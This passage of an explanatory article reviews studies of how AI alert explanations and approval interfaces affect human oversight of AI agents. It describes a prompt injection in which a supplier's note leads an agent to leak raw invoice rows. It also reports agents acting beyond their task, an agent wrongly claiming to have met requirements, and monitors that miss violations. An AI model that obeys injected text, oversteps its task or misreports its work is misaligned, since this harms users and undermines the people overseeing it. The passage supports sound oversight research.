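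Suppose reviewers in the example office act on 60 percent of alerts that come without an explanation and 80 percent of alerts that come with one, whether or not the alert is real.

| | Real alerts acted on | False alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 5.4 of 9 | 60 of 100 |
| With explanations | 7.2 of 9 | 80 of 100 |

The explanations lead to 1.8 more correct actions a day and 20 more unnecessary ones. With the made-up costs from the previous section, this is worthwhile if the action is a pause, because the extra pauses prevent $9,000 in losses and cause $1,000 in delays. If the action is a $5,000 rewrite of the agents' instructions, the unnecessary rewrites cost $100,000.

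Later studies have mostly found the same pattern. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16 percent, or 2 to 4 percentage points in the study's direct comparisons, but found no sign that they helped people tell right advice from wrong. Accepting more advice improves decisions when most of it is right, but would worsen them in a queue where 92 percent of alerts are false. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations increased reliance on an AI's predictions largely when the predictions were wrong, and that overall accuracy hardly changed.

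### Security analysts and wrong explanations

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested professional analysts with deliberately wrong explanations. Bono works at Microsoft, which makes the agent in the trial. The agent judges whether emails employees have reported are malicious. Each of 167 analysts classified 25 emails. One group worked without the agent, and another saw its verdicts and could open its justifications. A third worked through the emails in the agent's order without knowing about the agent.

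The agent had judged all of these emails correctly, so Bono reversed some verdicts and replaced their justifications. For example, a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365 got the justification for a harmless Microsoft 365 email. The table shows how often analysts' classifications matched the agent's verdict.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw it | Analysts without the agent |
|---|---|---|
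| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Not malicious, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Not malicious, wrong | 46% | 17% |

Only the differences in the last two rows are statistically significant. The analysts seem to have checked the agent's "malicious" verdicts for themselves but accepted its "not malicious" ones. They had some reason to do so, because Bono had told them that 95 percent of the "not malicious" verdicts were right, compared with 80 percent of the "malicious" ones. The trial can't separate the effect of the justification from that of the verdict, since the same group saw both.

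Whether this reliance helped depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm. Each analyst's queue contained 19 harmless emails with correct verdicts and one malicious email that the agent called harmless. On average, analysts who saw the verdicts correctly cleared four more harmless emails and missed 0.29 more malicious ones than analysts who didn't. On those 20 emails, they would have been better off without the agent if a miss did more than about 14 times as much harm as a false alarm. In the invoice example, a missed leak does 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary pause. A wrong "benign" label, which the LumiMAS classification agent sometimes gives, may therefore do more harm than a wrong accusation.

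Bono also estimated that analysts who reviewed only the emails the agent classified as malicious would find 6.5 times as many real threats per minute as analysts without the agent. Skipping the other emails accounted for 83 percent of this gain, and the verdicts and explanations together accounted for 17 percent. If alerts about automated workers are similar, ranking the 109 alerts better could save more time than improving their explanations.

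### People who oversee agents

No published experiment seems to compare alerts about automated workers with and without explanations. The closest study is probably *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), which examines approval requests. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the user has approved the recipient.

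The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to four interfaces. Each person decided on six harmful and six legitimate requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Description and exact tool inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The above, the user's restriction and a log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
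| The same facts, with a linked statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

The statement in the last row told reviewers that the file came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, without calling this a violation. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. With the statement, harmful approvals fell by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95 percent interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the statement may have had no effect. It also didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where the last two interfaces each led to 7 harmful approvals out of 30.

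This experiment used only correct statements, so it doesn't show how people respond to wrong ones. In a separate test without participants, the monitor behind the interface detected 89 percent of 120 violations. Reviewers would get no statement about the violations it missed.

Other studies suggest that describing an action clearly is not enough to make people refuse it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, analyzed 113 people who supervised a simulated agent. Some had written their own rules for types of action, such as spending money, and usually chose to have the agent ask each time. In this group, the agent carried out 148 actions that went beyond its task, 133 of them with a person's approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about coding agents. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act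 without asking, a choice the paper attributes to frequent, uninformative approval requests.

A warning may also hold people's attention only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code visibly failed its tests, and some contained defects that the tests didn't catch. Participants left 43 of 71 hidden defects unresolved, and in 79 percent of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They resolved half of the hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a reviewer may miss a hidden defect soon after handling an obvious one.

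### Designs against over-reliance

One way to avoid over-reliance is to have the reviewer decide before seeing the AI's verdict. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a deployed review process in which the first human reviewer does not see the language-model judge's output. A reviewer sees the judge's reasoning only if the case is escalated. This keeps the judge's output from influencing the first decision, but it can make a later explanation less useful. In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025), people who decided before seeing any explanation tended to keep their decision whether or not the first explanation they saw was accurate.

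Another design presents evidence for and against each possibility and leaves the verdict to the reviewer. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. SHAP values showed how each feature of an alert counted for or against each type of attack. When participants saw all the features, they classified 65 percent of alerts correctly, and none recognized a difficult false alarm. When they saw only the features the system selected as relevant, accuracy rose to 87 percent and 7 of the 13 recognized a similar false alarm. When they could switch between the two views, accuracy was again 65 percent and nobody recognized the false alarm, but this condition always came last, when they may have been tired. All three conditions included evidence on both sides, so the study supports selecting evidence carefully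 but doesn't show whether reasons against an alert help by themselves.

Stating uncertainty is simpler, but a confidence level alone may not help much. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) had 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students judge simulated alerts with four kinds of explanation. Rajhans works at Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor.

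| Explanation | Accuracy | Average time | Workload, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18 s | 38 |
| Reasons in prose | 71% | 17 s | 42 |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21 s | 58 |
| Confidence display with optional reasons | 82% | 19 s | 50 |

The difference in workload between the last two rows was statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. Participants read prose fastest, but novices sometimes accepted it uncritically. The counterfactual explanations took more effort, perhaps because participants could change the inputs and see how the verdict changed. Every alert came with an explanation, so the results rank the four designs but don't show whether any of them is better than a bare alert.

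An explanation is easier to check when each claim links to the log. This matters because an AI assistant for security analysts defeats its purpose if checking its work takes longer than handling the alert by hand (*It is Not Yet Another Tool*, 2026). But links can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked each to the relevant steps. Twelve employees of a technology company judged whether an agent's answers were correct, using this interface for some answers and an ordinary log for others.

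Participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary log. Overall accuracy was similar, at 77 and 73 percent. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the log. The interface repeated the agent's mistakes, so it gave a green check mark to a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these marks may have contributed to the false confidence. In an alert, a program could assign the marks by checking each claim against the log instead of relying on the agent's account.

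An operator can test these designs on its own reviewers with past alerts whose outcomes are known. Reviewers would see some alerts without an explanation, some with a correct one and some with a wrong one. The mix of real and false alerts would match what they normally face. The operator should record how often reviewers accept real alerts and how often they accept false ones, since an overall accuracy figure can hide the fact that they accept more of both. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also recommends having people review a sample of cases that the monitor did not flag, including kinds it is likely to miss. This gives an estimate of how many faults the monitor misses and may help reviewers stay familiar with ordinary behavior.
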